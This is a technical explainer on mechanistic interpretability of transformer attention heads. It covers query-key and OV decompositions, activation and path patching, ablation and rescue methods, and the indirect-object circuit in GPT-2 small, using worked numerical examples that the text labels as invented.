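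An intervention gives stronger evidence than overlap. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, used one on a task much like Alex's. The prompts list nine objects in nine boxes, such as jam in box Z, and then ask which box holds one of them. To find the directions that a head uses for a match, they average the products of query and key vectors over matching cases, and subtract the same average over non-matching cases:

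$$\Delta C = E[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - E[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

If the two sets are otherwise equal, the difference isolates that one kind of match, and the SVD of that difference gives the directions. In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, they looked at heads that attend to the correct box at least 30% of the time. Matching by the object's place in the list usually took two or three dimensions, and matching by its identity took nine or ten. They then swapped the key vectors' coordinates in these subspaces between the correct box and a randomly chosen one. Swapping either subspace moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

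Lee and colleagues could also split each score into a part for place, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. Where the two subspaces overlap, the shared part is counted under whichever one the analyst removes first. In one example, two wrong boxes each received some score, one for its place and the other for its object, and this would be hard to notice after the softmax. For Alex's task, the same subtraction could compare the latest value of a key with its stale values to isolate whatever favours recent writes. The analyst would have to think of that contrast beforehand, since the method only finds the kinds of match that someone specifies. It also failed to recover the right number of dimensions in toy heads that had too few dimensions for both kinds of match, because the two kinds shared a space.

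### Tracing attention by singular vectors

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) reported that in GPT-2, a few singular directions account for a head's score on the "Alice and Bob" task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) base a tracing method, ACC++, on this sparsity. ACC++ combines the two decompositions above. A candidate signal is the output of one earlier component along one singular direction, at either the query or the key position.

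The method ranks the candidate signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, using integrated gradients (a technique that averages the gradient as the input moves from a baseline to its real value). It removes the top candidate, recomputes the weight, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation for why the head attended there. ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats this procedure upstream to build a graph for a single prompt. ACC++ needs one forward pass and no altered prompts.

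An earlier version, ACC, chose components and directions separately and worked with a linear stand-in for the softmax. On the "Alice and Bob" task the new graphs are much smaller:

| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Signals with a usable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Most signals use a single singular direction. The last column counts those for which a language model could write a description that fitted strongly activating text significantly better than random text. Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive, because a language model also judged the fit. The smaller graphs show that removing the remaining signals is enough to break the attention, but not that the discarded edges were irrelevant to the answer.

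The graphs showed that one head can attend to a name for different reasons. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 Small mark Kelly as the second item in a pair. A later head, 9.9, matches this mark and attends to Kelly. When the right answer comes first in the pair, 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A list of important heads would include 9.9 in both cases without showing this difference.

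ACC++ stops tracing at MLPs, so it doesn't identify what caused an MLP to write a signal. That would be a serious gap in Alex's model if the first MLP shapes the representation of keys, which is one of his hypotheses. The method also relies on a heuristic threshold for the attention weight.

### Anthropic's attribution to pairs of features

Components and singular directions don't come with meanings. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, therefore expand the score in features that a separate network has learned. This network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each residual vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, plus a bias and an error. Substituting that sum on both sides of the score gives

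$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, a_g\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

where $v_f$ is a feature's direction and $a_f$ its strength, with $f$ ranging over features at the query position and $g$ over those at the key position. This is the double sum again, with features in place of components. Sorting the terms by size gives a list of feature pairs that a person can read.

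The method fills a gap in Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on one prompt. Those graphs held attention patterns fixed to keep the influences linear. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graphs could show that it carried "Sally" forward from its first mention, but not why the heads attended to that token. Kamath and colleagues write that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

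Head loadings help identify which heads need explaining. A head's loading is its share of the influence of one feature on another, calculated by multiplying the attention weight by how strongly the head's OV matrix turns the first feature into the second. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so features are placed at every layer and loadings are computed only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that influences through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

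In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads combine two preferences, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in the input these heads use to compute their attention scores. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that the untouched heads otherwise compensate.

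"Aunt Mary Sue" produces two separate matches. "Mary" at the query position matches a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and features for names of aunts and uncles match each other. The cross terms are weak, so a single pair of directions could not describe the score.

For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Part of this preference comes from the query bias, so that part exists even without a cue that the prompt is multiple-choice. Moving the feature to another option changed the model's answer. The graph could not show where the feature came from, because error terms hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

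In another example, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query-side input to these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The researchers had initially hypothesised that the model would work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one stated, but it did not clearly do so.

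### Softmax, distance and use

These decompositions are all exact for the attention score, but the head uses the attention weight, which depends on the scores at all positions. Kamath and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their method. The method computes negative contributions and contributions at competing positions, but a person still has to look through them to find out why the head did not attend elsewhere.

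The effect of removing a term also depends on the size of the lead. With one rival, a lead of 5 gives the support 99% of the weight, and removing a term worth 2 leaves 95%. Removing the same term from a lead of 1 reduces the weight from 73% to 27%. If two terms each contribute 4 to a lead of 8, removing either one barely changes the weight, but removing both eliminates the preference. ACC++ addresses both problems by recomputing the full softmax after each removal, but because it removes signals greedily, it may not find the smallest set.

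Position can enter the score without passing through the residual stream. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. As García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, write it, the score then depends on the offset between the two positions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The matrix in the middle, and in general its singular vectors, change with distance, so a head could match keys well at five tokens and badly at fifty. ACC++ recovers a single matrix per head by applying the rotations to the token vectors first, so the same residual vector becomes a different input at each position. In models that add a position vector to the embedding instead, position is another contributor to the double sum. Kamath and colleagues did not settle the effect of position even in the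 "Aunt" example, where a head should presumably attend most to the most recent of several names. The latest-write problem in Alex's task has the same form.

Finally, a high score does not show that the model uses what the head copies. The copied information may be irrelevant to the answer, or later components may not use it or may cancel it. One of Alex's measures multiplies the separation by a score for how well the head's OV matrix promotes the correct value, so a head that selects well but copies nothing useful scores zero. The product can mislead, because a head that attends more to the distractors and suppresses the correct value makes both factors negative and also gets a positive score.

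## What does a head carry from the position it attends to?

What a head copies from a position depends on its OV matrix and on what earlier components have written there. Let $\alpha_j$ be the attention weight from the prediction position to position $j$, and $x_j$ the normalised stream at $j$. The head adds

$$h = \sum_j \alpha_j\, o_j, \qquad o_j = W_O W_V\, x_j$$

so its direct contribution to the answer margin is also a sum over source positions:

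$$\frac{w \cdot (h - \bar{h})}{\sigma} = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \mu_j, \qquad \mu_j = \frac{w \cdot (o_j - \bar{o}_j)}{\sigma}$$

Here $w$ is the direction that separates the correct value from a stated competitor, as in direct logit attribution. The OV value margin $\mu_j$ measures how much copying from position $j$ favours the correct value. It is what the head would add to the margin if all its attention were on $j$ and $\sigma$ stayed the same.

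In the eight-token stream, suppose the upper head gives position 3 (V12) a weight of 0.8 and position 6 (V04) a weight of 0.2. Suppose also that copying V12 gives a margin of 3 over V04, and copying V04 gives a margin of −1. With these invented numbers, the head contributes 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2. Moving all the attention to position 3 would raise the contribution to 3.0, but so would strengthening the OV matrix until V12 had a margin of 4, so the total alone doesn't show whether attention or copying improved.

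Heads that attend to the same position can copy different information from it. In the language model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, most heads in one layer attend at least weakly to the previous token, but their OV matrices read from largely separate subspaces. This may be because several heads together can read more from that token than one low-rank head could.

### Why raw embeddings can mislead

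For each head in a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues multiply the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices into one table, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, which gives the effect on every logit of attending to each token. If a head copies, attending to a token should raise that token's own logit, and the table should have mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copy. They warn that even when all the eigenvalues are positive, attending to some tokens can still lower those tokens' own logits. For the key-value task, a more direct check is to compare how much each of the 128 values raises its own logit with how much it raises the logits of the other 127.

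The table is accurate for a first-layer head, which reads little besides embeddings. Later heads read a stream that also contains other components' outputs, which may encode a token's identity in new directions. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that subtracting the raw token embedding from GPT-2 small's stream just after the first MLP slightly improved the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044 over 3,000 documents. The later layers evidently get the information they need about each token from the first MLP's output. An analyst who tests an OV matrix only on raw embeddings might therefore miss that it copies this output well.

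*Copy Suppression* uses an "effective embedding", which includes the first MLP's output but nothing from other tokens. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) also starts from the residual stream after the first MLP. It multiplies that vector by a head's OV matrix, converts the result to logits, and counts how often the expected token is among the top five.

A table built from embeddings can also miss some of what a head writes. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports that a first-layer OV matrix in a small transformer roughly copies the residual vectors it receives, scaled by 2.1 to 2.5, and copies random vectors less well. The matrix also seems to write some information outside the space that the embeddings span.

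Even an effective embedding leaves out context. When head L2H1 in Alex's model reads the vector at position 3, the two earlier layers may already have added the key, the position or a sign that the value is stale. The safest way to find $\mu_j$ is to apply the OV matrix to the vectors from an actual run.

### Patching the pattern and the values separately

Copying a head's whole output from one run into another changes its attention and its values together. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave the language model Pythia-410M prompts with 50 copies of one symbol followed by 150 of another, or 150 of the first followed by 50 of the second, and measured its preference between two answer words. Replacing one head's output with its mean output from the other condition reproduced the change in preference to within 3% on average. The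 two prompts have different symbols at 100 positions, and the head may also attend to those positions differently, so the patch doesn't show which difference mattered.

To separate the two, write $\alpha_1, V_1$ for the attention pattern and values in one run and $\alpha_2, V_2$ for those in another. A pattern patch gives the second run $\alpha_1 V_2$, and a value patch gives it $\alpha_2 V_1$. The full difference between the runs has three parts:

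$$\alpha_1 V_1 - \alpha_2 V_2 = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)V_2 + \alpha_2(V_1 - V_2) + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)(V_1 - V_2)$$

Because of the last term, the separate effects of patching the pattern and the values need not sum to the effect of patching both. Suppose the second run is the eight-token stream, and the first run has the same two writes in reverse order, with V04 at position 3 and V12 at position 6. The head contributes 2.2 in both runs. Patching only the pattern makes the head attend mostly to V04, and its contribution falls to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2. Patching only the values also gives −0.2. Patching both gives 2.2 again, so an analyst who patched only the head's whole output would see no effect.

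In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. They chose pairs of runs in which patching a head's attention pattern should give a different answer from patching its whole output. In the first run, the model has to follow an arrow from C to D. In the second, it has to follow one from A to B, but the input also contains an arrow from C to E. Patching the first run's attention pattern into the second should make the head attend to the arrow from C and read E, while patching the whole output should produce D.

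| Patch | Predicted answer | Small graph model | Ouro-2.6B (a looped language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern only | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Whole output | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

The patches covered one head in the graph model and sixteen in Ouro. Wu and colleagues kept only cases in which the graph model had represented the current and next nodes correctly before the patch, so the percentages don't describe every input.

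They also trained a linear layer that changes the model's state so that the next loop gives a chosen answer, and tested how much of this effect the attention pattern carries. In the graph model, it carries part of the effect. Patching the attention pattern from a steered run into an unsteered run raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, and the reverse patch lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. In Ouro, the pattern carries nearly all of the effect. Patching the pattern alone gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 for full steering and none for the values alone.

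Some patches isolate a head's keys or values. In a model that reads images and text, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses a key patch, which keeps the receiving run's query and recomputes the attention scores with another run's image keys. Unlike a pattern patch, it excludes any change in the query. The matching value patch keeps the receiving run's attention weights and uses the other run's image values.

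Patching the residual stream gives an analyst less control than patching a head's internals, because later heads compute both keys and values from the stream. The analyst might then credit the content at a position for an effect of extra attention to it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that this risk is greater when an algorithm has learned which direction to patch. Such a patch can draw more attention to the patched position even if the head reads none of the difference between the two runs. Freezing the attention weights separates the effect of the content from the effect of the attention.

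### The four-condition audit

Alex's toolkit, which is one person's unreviewed work, applies this separation to the key-value task. A command in the *Analysis CLI Guide*, "ov-write-progress-report", compares a head's real attention with attention forced onto the support position, each with real and with shuffled values. These controls act at the readout, so they concern what the head adds directly to the logits. The guide describes the design without giving measured values. In the invented example, if shuffling replaces V12 with an unrelated value whose margin is zero, the four conditions give:

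| Attention | Real values | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Forced onto the support | 3.0 | 0.0 |

If forcing the attention raises the margin a lot, the OV matrix copies well and the problem is where the head attends. If the margin stays low, the head doesn't write the value in a form that the unembedding can use, though a later component might still use it. The same head could show both patterns at different checkpoints.

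The real attention can also do better than the forced attention. This could happen if the head attends to the copy of V12 in an earlier read, a position the audit doesn't count as support.

A margin that persists after the shuffle calls for caution, because the head may be adding much the same vector on every read or taking its useful content from positions that the shuffle left alone. Comparing the two shuffled conditions helps distinguish these explanations, because forcing the attention onto the shuffled support excludes the other positions.

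### Two product scores

The guide names two scores that came out of this audit for tracking a head's output through training:

$$S_{\text{mass}} = \alpha_{\text{support}} \times \mu_{\text{support}}, \qquad S_{\text{QK}} = \text{separation} \times \mu_{\text{support}}$$

In the example, the first score is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. It is higher than the head's contribution of 2.2 because it leaves out what the head copies from position 6. For the second score, a split of 0.8 to 0.2 between two positions implies a separation of about 1.4, so the score is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2, which is no longer a contribution to the margin. If the separation grew from 5 to 10, the second score would double, even though the support already has 99% of the attention at a separation of 5. The first score levels off as the weight approaches 1. It also avoids the double negatives that can inflate the second score, because an attention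 weight is never negative.

Neither score shows which of its factors changed. If the weight is 0.4 and the margin is 1.5, doubling either one raises the first score from 0.6 to 1.2. This matters when tracing how a route developed. In *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, Alex measured routing and copying separately in six training runs. Copying reached its threshold first in four runs and routing first in one, while in the sixth only copying reached its threshold. One run passed the copying threshold at epoch 1 and the routing threshold at epoch 17. In that run, a product would have risen with the routing score, without showing that good copying had appeared sixteen epochs earlier. Those scores came from the best head for each role, which was not always the same head, so the product for a single head could have a different history. Plotting both factors next to the product shows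 which one changed.

### The value-code test

The OV value margin measures only one direction, from the competitor to the correct value. Alex's value-code test is broader and checks whether the value information at the support position can replace the value information at the prediction position.

The tool first finds a set of directions, say 16, that encode value identity in the stream at the support position after the second layer, and another set at the prediction position after the third. It then fits an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from the coordinates along the first set to those along the second, and tests the map on reads not used for fitting. The example command takes at most 256 records and fits on three quarters of them. With 128 possible values, that is one or two records per value, so the map has little chance to learn each value separately.

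The rescue step removes the value code from the prediction position and puts the mapped version in its place. If $P$ projects onto the 16 directions and $\hat{c}$ is the mapped code,

$$r = x - Px, \qquad \text{rescue} = m(r + \hat{c}) - m(r)$$

where $m$ is the margin. Suppose that removing the code lowers the margin from 3.0 to 0.5, and the mapped code brings it back to 2.5. The rescue is 2.0 out of a possible 2.5. The tool finds the possible total by putting the original code back. If that total is small, the 16 directions weren't important to begin with, and a successful map would mean little.

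Three controls help to interpret a rescue:

- Shuffling the answer values breaks the link between a read and its value. If the shuffled version rescues just as much, the benefit comes from restoring a typical vector and not from the identity of the value.
- Using the wrong support value should fail, and may make the margin worse, because a map that works should then transfer the wrong answer.
- Using a random subspace tests whether any set of directions of the same size would do.

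*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses similar controls when it patches head outputs. The rescue must be larger than the rescue from each of two control patches, one taken from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and the other using the same number of heads outside the circuit.

Alex's tool can also add context from the prediction position after the second layer. The guide includes this because the same support code may need a different interpretation depending on the state at that position. The version with context alone is an important comparison because, if it restores almost all of the behaviour, an earlier head may already have moved the answer to that position, leaving little for the third layer to do.

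Only the normalisation and the unembedding follow the third layer's MLP, so this patch cannot redirect any later attention. The problem raised in *Whose Effect Is It?* would return if the analyst chose an earlier stage. But because the patch comes so late, a rescue doesn't show that the model uses position 3. The answer is the support value by definition, so a code for V12 at position 3 will predict a code for V12 at the prediction position even if the model took V12 from an earlier read. To show that the model uses position 3, an analyst has to change the value code there and check whether the code at the prediction position changes with it.

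The project's *Reproducibility* page states one result, that after training the prediction position carries a broad code for value identity. It gives no figures, and it presents the contextual rescue only as a test. It also lists a fair control for removing the value code. Eight keys differ along at most seven directions, so the control removes seven value directions and, separately, seven key directions. Another check keeps 127 value directions and discards the rest. Because the stream has only 128 dimensions, that check removes almost nothing and would be easy to pass.

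### Outputs that matter only to later components

The lower head in the proposed key-value route would do badly on most of these measures, because its output matters only as part of the upper head's key. The relevant quantity is therefore its term in the upper head's attention score:

$$\frac{x_8^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{upper}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{lower}}\, x_2}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The relevant direction is now the one given by the upper head's QK matrix for this query, which replaces $w$. If a neuron reads the output instead, the relevant direction is the neuron's input direction.

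Alex's project looks for MLPs that read what a head writes. For each of five further training seeds, the *Reproducibility* page lists a selected path for the write side of the circuit, and every path runs from a head into the MLP of the same layer. The filenames suggest that the search was specifically for outputs that MLPs read, so this pattern may be a result of how the search was set up rather than a property of the models.

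*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to tell whether a head's output acts through later attention. A full ablation sets the output to zero, and all later heads recompute their attention. A pattern-preserving ablation also zeroes the output but reuses the attention weights from an intact run. The two gave similar results in that paper. They should differ sharply for the lower head in the key-value route, because the upper head would still attend preferentially to V12 only if the old weights were reused. If both ablations lowered the margin equally, the lower head would be acting through later values or MLPs, and its role in the proposed route would be wrong.

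## How does an intervention show that one path carries an effect?

In an intervention, the analyst replaces an activation and chooses where the replacement comes from and which later activations to recompute. A pattern-preserving ablation, for example, recomputes some later activations and holds the rest fixed. If the analyst recomputes all later activations, the result measures the component's effect through all paths combined. To measure the effect through a single path, the analyst has to hold the activations on the other paths at their original values.

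Two streams that differ in one token will serve as an example:

| Run | Stream | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | W K00 V12 W K03 V04 R K00 | V12 |
| Source | W K00 V12 W K03 V04 R K03 | V04 |

Suppose that a lower head tags each value with its key, the first MLP writes a second version of the tag, and two upper heads attend to the value whose tag matches the queried key. The numbers in this example are invented. In the base run, V12 leads V04 by 4 in the upper heads' attention scores, and each version of the tag supplies half of that lead. Both heads then give V12 about 98% of their attention and V04 about 2%. If the upper heads copied only V12, the stronger one would add 2 to the margin of V12 over V04 and the weaker one would add 1. If they copied only V04, they would subtract the same amounts. The margin is therefore 2.89 in the base run (1.93 from the stronger head and 0.96 from the weaker)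 and −2.89 in the source run.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

To find out what the model loses without a component, the analyst runs the model on the base input, replaces the component's output and recomputes everything after it. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is rarely neutral. A component may add much the same vector on every input, and later weights may depend on that vector. If the lower head's output always includes a part that means "a value stands here", zeroing the output removes that part along with the key. Zeroing also changes LayerNorm's divisor. Later components then receive a vector unlike any in training, so the margin may fall because they malfunction rather than because they lack the key. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy and suggested as a possible reason that later components rely on the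 average output of the ablated one.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps what is constant, so the result depends on the choice of set. Wang and colleagues studied unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere together and John then gives something to someone. GPT-2 small completes them with "Mary". One name occurs twice in every such sentence, and the correct answer depends on this repetition. Averaging over these sentences would preserve the signal of repetition, so the researchers averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged within each sentence template, because the same position can hold a name in one template and a verb in another.

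The average of eight key tags isn't the tag of any key, so a mean can also be a vector that the model never produces. Resampled ablation avoids this by inserting the component's output from another, randomly chosen input, though that output may not fit the rest of the run. It can also add misleading information. For example, if the inserted output tags V04 with K00, the model will score the wrong answer above the right one. The analyst therefore averages the result over many draws. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes inserting the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss.

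### Activation patching, necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching works like resampled ablation, except that the analyst designs the source input to differ from the base input in one chosen respect. The analyst runs the model on the source and saves the component's output, then runs it on the base with that output inserted and recomputes everything after it. The change in the margin shows how much of the difference between the two inputs the component carries.

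With $m$ for the margin, $c$ for the component, $\bar{c}$ for its average output and $c_{\text{source}}$ for its output in the source run, two shares describe a component:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{m(\text{base}) - m(\text{base};\, c \leftarrow \bar{c})}{m(\text{base})}$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{m(\text{base};\, c \leftarrow c_{\text{source}}) - m(\text{base})}{m(\text{source}) - m(\text{base})}$$

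The average output of the stronger upper head at position 8 over many streams favours neither value. Replacing the head's output with this average therefore removes its contribution of 1.93 and lowers the margin from 2.89 to 0.96, so its necessity is 1.93/2.89, or 67%. Inserting its output from the source run instead changes its contribution from 1.93 to −1.93 and the margin from 2.89 to −0.96. This change covers 3.86 of the 5.78 difference in margin between the two runs, so the head's sufficiency is also 67%.

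Averaging the output of the lower head at positions 3 and 6 removes the difference between the two tags. The first MLP reads those tags, so its output no longer distinguishes them either. The upper heads then divide their attention equally and the margin falls to zero, so the lower head's necessity is 100%. But its sufficiency is zero, because the two streams are identical up to position 7 and the head writes the same vectors in both runs. If the source instead swapped the keys of the two writes ("W K03 V12 W K00 V04 R K00"), the head's outputs would differ between the runs, and patching them would close the whole gap. Sufficiency therefore depends on the pair of inputs as well as the component.

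Neither share has to lie between 0 and 100%. A component that opposes the answer has negative necessity, and a base margin close to zero makes necessity scores very large. Necessity can also come out too low. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup component may take over when the analyst removes the main one.

Bhardia and colleagues used the second formula for the number comparisons described above. Their base prompt has the answer "No", and their source prompt has the same two numbers in reverse order. In Qwen2.5-3b, patching head 24.5 (in layer 24) at the last position closes 37% of the gap, and patching head 24.7 closes 20%.

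### Path patching

After an activation patch, the new output reaches every later component that reads it. Path patching shows it to one chosen receiver only. The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. The version that Wang and colleagues introduced takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the source and save all activations.
2. Run it on the base and save all activations.
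3. Run it on the base again with the sending head set to its source output and every other head frozen at its base output. Recompute the MLPs and normalisations, and record what the receiver would get.
4. Run it on the base a last time, give the receiver the recorded input, and recompute everything after it. Compare the margin with that of the ordinary base run.

Freezing the other heads in the third pass removes any influence that reaches the receiver through them. In the fourth pass, no component after the receiver is frozen, so the measurement includes all the effects of the change on the rest of the model.

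| Method | What the analyst inserts | What stays at base values | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero, an average or a random input's output | Nothing later | What does the model lose without this component? |
| Activation patching | The component's output from the source run | Nothing later | How much of the difference between the inputs does it carry? |
| Path patching | The sender's source output, for one receiver only | The other heads between sender and receiver | How much of the difference passes along this link? |

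"Direct" has a wider meaning here than in direct logit attribution. The MLPs recompute in the third pass, so a head that affects the logits through an MLP still counts as acting on them directly. In the invented model, both versions of the tag would appear as one link from the lower head to the upper heads' keys. To separate them, the analyst would also have to freeze the first MLP.

A link can matter even when patching whole heads does not identify its sender as important. In Qwen2.5-3b, patching the links from head 20.12 to heads 24.5 and 24.7 crosses 15% and 10% of the gap, respectively. But 20.12 is not among the ten highest-scoring heads that Bhardia and colleagues list from whole-head patching, even though the tenth crosses only 2%. They patched whole heads only at the last position, so 20.12's useful output may be at an earlier one. Their statement that the structure is consistent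 across the Qwen models also needs qualifying, because the strongest link crosses 40% of the gap in Qwen3-1.7b, but none that they list crosses more than 2% in Qwen3-4b.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

Wang and colleagues describe path patching as a generalisation of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here, the lower head is the cause and the first MLP is the intermediate step. Let $c$ be the head's output at the value positions, $\bar{c}$ its average, and $M(c)$ the MLP's resulting output. The margin $m(c, M)$ depends on what the upper heads receive from the head and the MLP.

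$$\text{total loss} = m(c, M(c)) - m(\bar{c}, M(\bar{c}))$$
$$\text{direct loss} = m(c, M(c)) - m(\bar{c}, M(c))$$
$$\text{mediated loss} = m(c, M(c)) - m(c, M(\bar{c}))$$

For the direct loss, the upper heads receive the lower head's average output instead of its real output, while the MLP's output stays unchanged. For the mediated loss, the upper heads receive the lower head's real output, but the MLP's output is recomputed from the lower head's average output.

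| Tag from the lower head | Tag from the first MLP | Lead in attention score | Attention on V12 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 4 | 98% | 2.89 |
| Averaged out | Intact | 2 | 88% | 2.28 |
| Intact | Lost | 2 | 88% | 2.28 |
| Averaged out | Lost | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |

The direct loss and the mediated loss are each 0.61, or 21% of the total. They add up to 42%, although the two paths together carry the whole effect. The other 58% of the effect disappears only when both paths fail, because when only one fails, V12 keeps half its lead and the softmax still strongly favours it.

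The shares can also add up to more than the total. If a neuron fires only when it receives two signals at once, blocking either signal removes the entire effect, and the shares sum to 200%. The same happens when one mediator feeds another, because an effect that passes through an MLP and then an upper head counts in full for each. Shares are certain to sum to the total only if the mediators don't feed one another, the paths cover every way the effect can travel, and their contributions simply add.

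### Rescue

A rescue experiment removes an early component, restores one later activation to its original value and measures how much of the behaviour returns. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) explains the logic by analogy with biology, where researchers disable a gene and then reintroduce it or a substitute. If the lost function comes back, this is strong evidence that the gene contributes to it. In the notation above,

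$$\text{rescue} = \frac{m(\bar{c}, M(c)) - m(\bar{c}, M(\bar{c}))}{m(c, M(c)) - m(\bar{c}, M(\bar{c}))}$$

Averaging out the lower head reduces the margin to zero. Restoring the first MLP's original output brings it back to 2.28, a rescue of 79%, yet blocking the path through the same MLP reduced the margin by only 21%. Both figures are correct, because the 21% measures the path's contribution while the direct path works and the 79% measures it when the direct path has failed. By definition, the direct loss and the unnormalised rescue always sum to the total loss, here 0.61 + 2.28 = 2.89. Reporting only one of the two percentages can make the MLP look marginal or dominant.

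Apart from the value-code rescue described above, the *Analysis CLI Guide* from Alex's unreviewed one-person project documents two commands that remove an early component and restore something later, but it gives no results for either. One restores the residual state at a later stage. Restoring it at every position would always give a complete rescue, because later layers read nothing else. The other command, which the guide describes as stricter, restores only what one later component wrote. To separate a head's output from the bias that all heads in the layer share, this command runs the layer with only that head on and subtracts the result of running it with all heads off. It can also restore several components in model order, recomputing the states in between.

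A rescue shows that removing the early component changed the later one's output and that this change affected the behaviour, but it doesn't show how the removal caused the change. Restoring the stronger upper head's original output would return 67% of the margin whether the removal had disturbed that head's keys, queries or values. To find out which, the analyst has to use path patching to restore one of those inputs at a time.

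### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Path patching became a standard tool through the "Mary and John" task, known as indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They used 15 sentence templates, each with the first two names in both orders, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Their source sentences kept the template but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

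The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output. They patched each head's path to the logits and found three with a large positive effect, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name, and their OV matrices copy names, so the researchers called them name movers.

The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to Mary. They patched only the links into the name movers' queries, arguing that the values just copy names and that Mary's key probably carries little information about the task. The second point is sound, because Mary comes before the second "John", and nothing at her position can depend on a later repetition. Four heads stood out (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), and patching all four links made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to Mary. The four heads attend from the last word to the second "John",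 and the researchers named them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject of the sentence.

The S-inhibition heads depended mostly on their values. Patching links into those values at the second "John" identified four more heads. Two attend back to the first "John", and two are induction heads that attend to the word after it. Patching links into the induction heads' keys then identified two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Elhage and colleagues had found the same pairing of previous-token heads with induction heads in their two-layer model.

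| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the position after it |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Signal the repetition by attending to the first "John" itself |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Move that signal to the last position, into the name movers' queries |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy Mary to the output |
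| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers fail |

The 26 heads include three weaker ones, two induction and one duplicate-token, that act through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

Activation patching then showed what the S-inhibition heads send. The signal could contain the repeated name itself or the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one or both of these pointed to the other name, and patched the heads' outputs from there. The resulting margins fit a simple sum:

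$$m \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error is 7% of the original margin. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Inverting both signals changed the margin from 3.55 to −3.16. If the model prefers the right name equally strongly in the altered sentences, these four heads have a sufficiency of about 95%.

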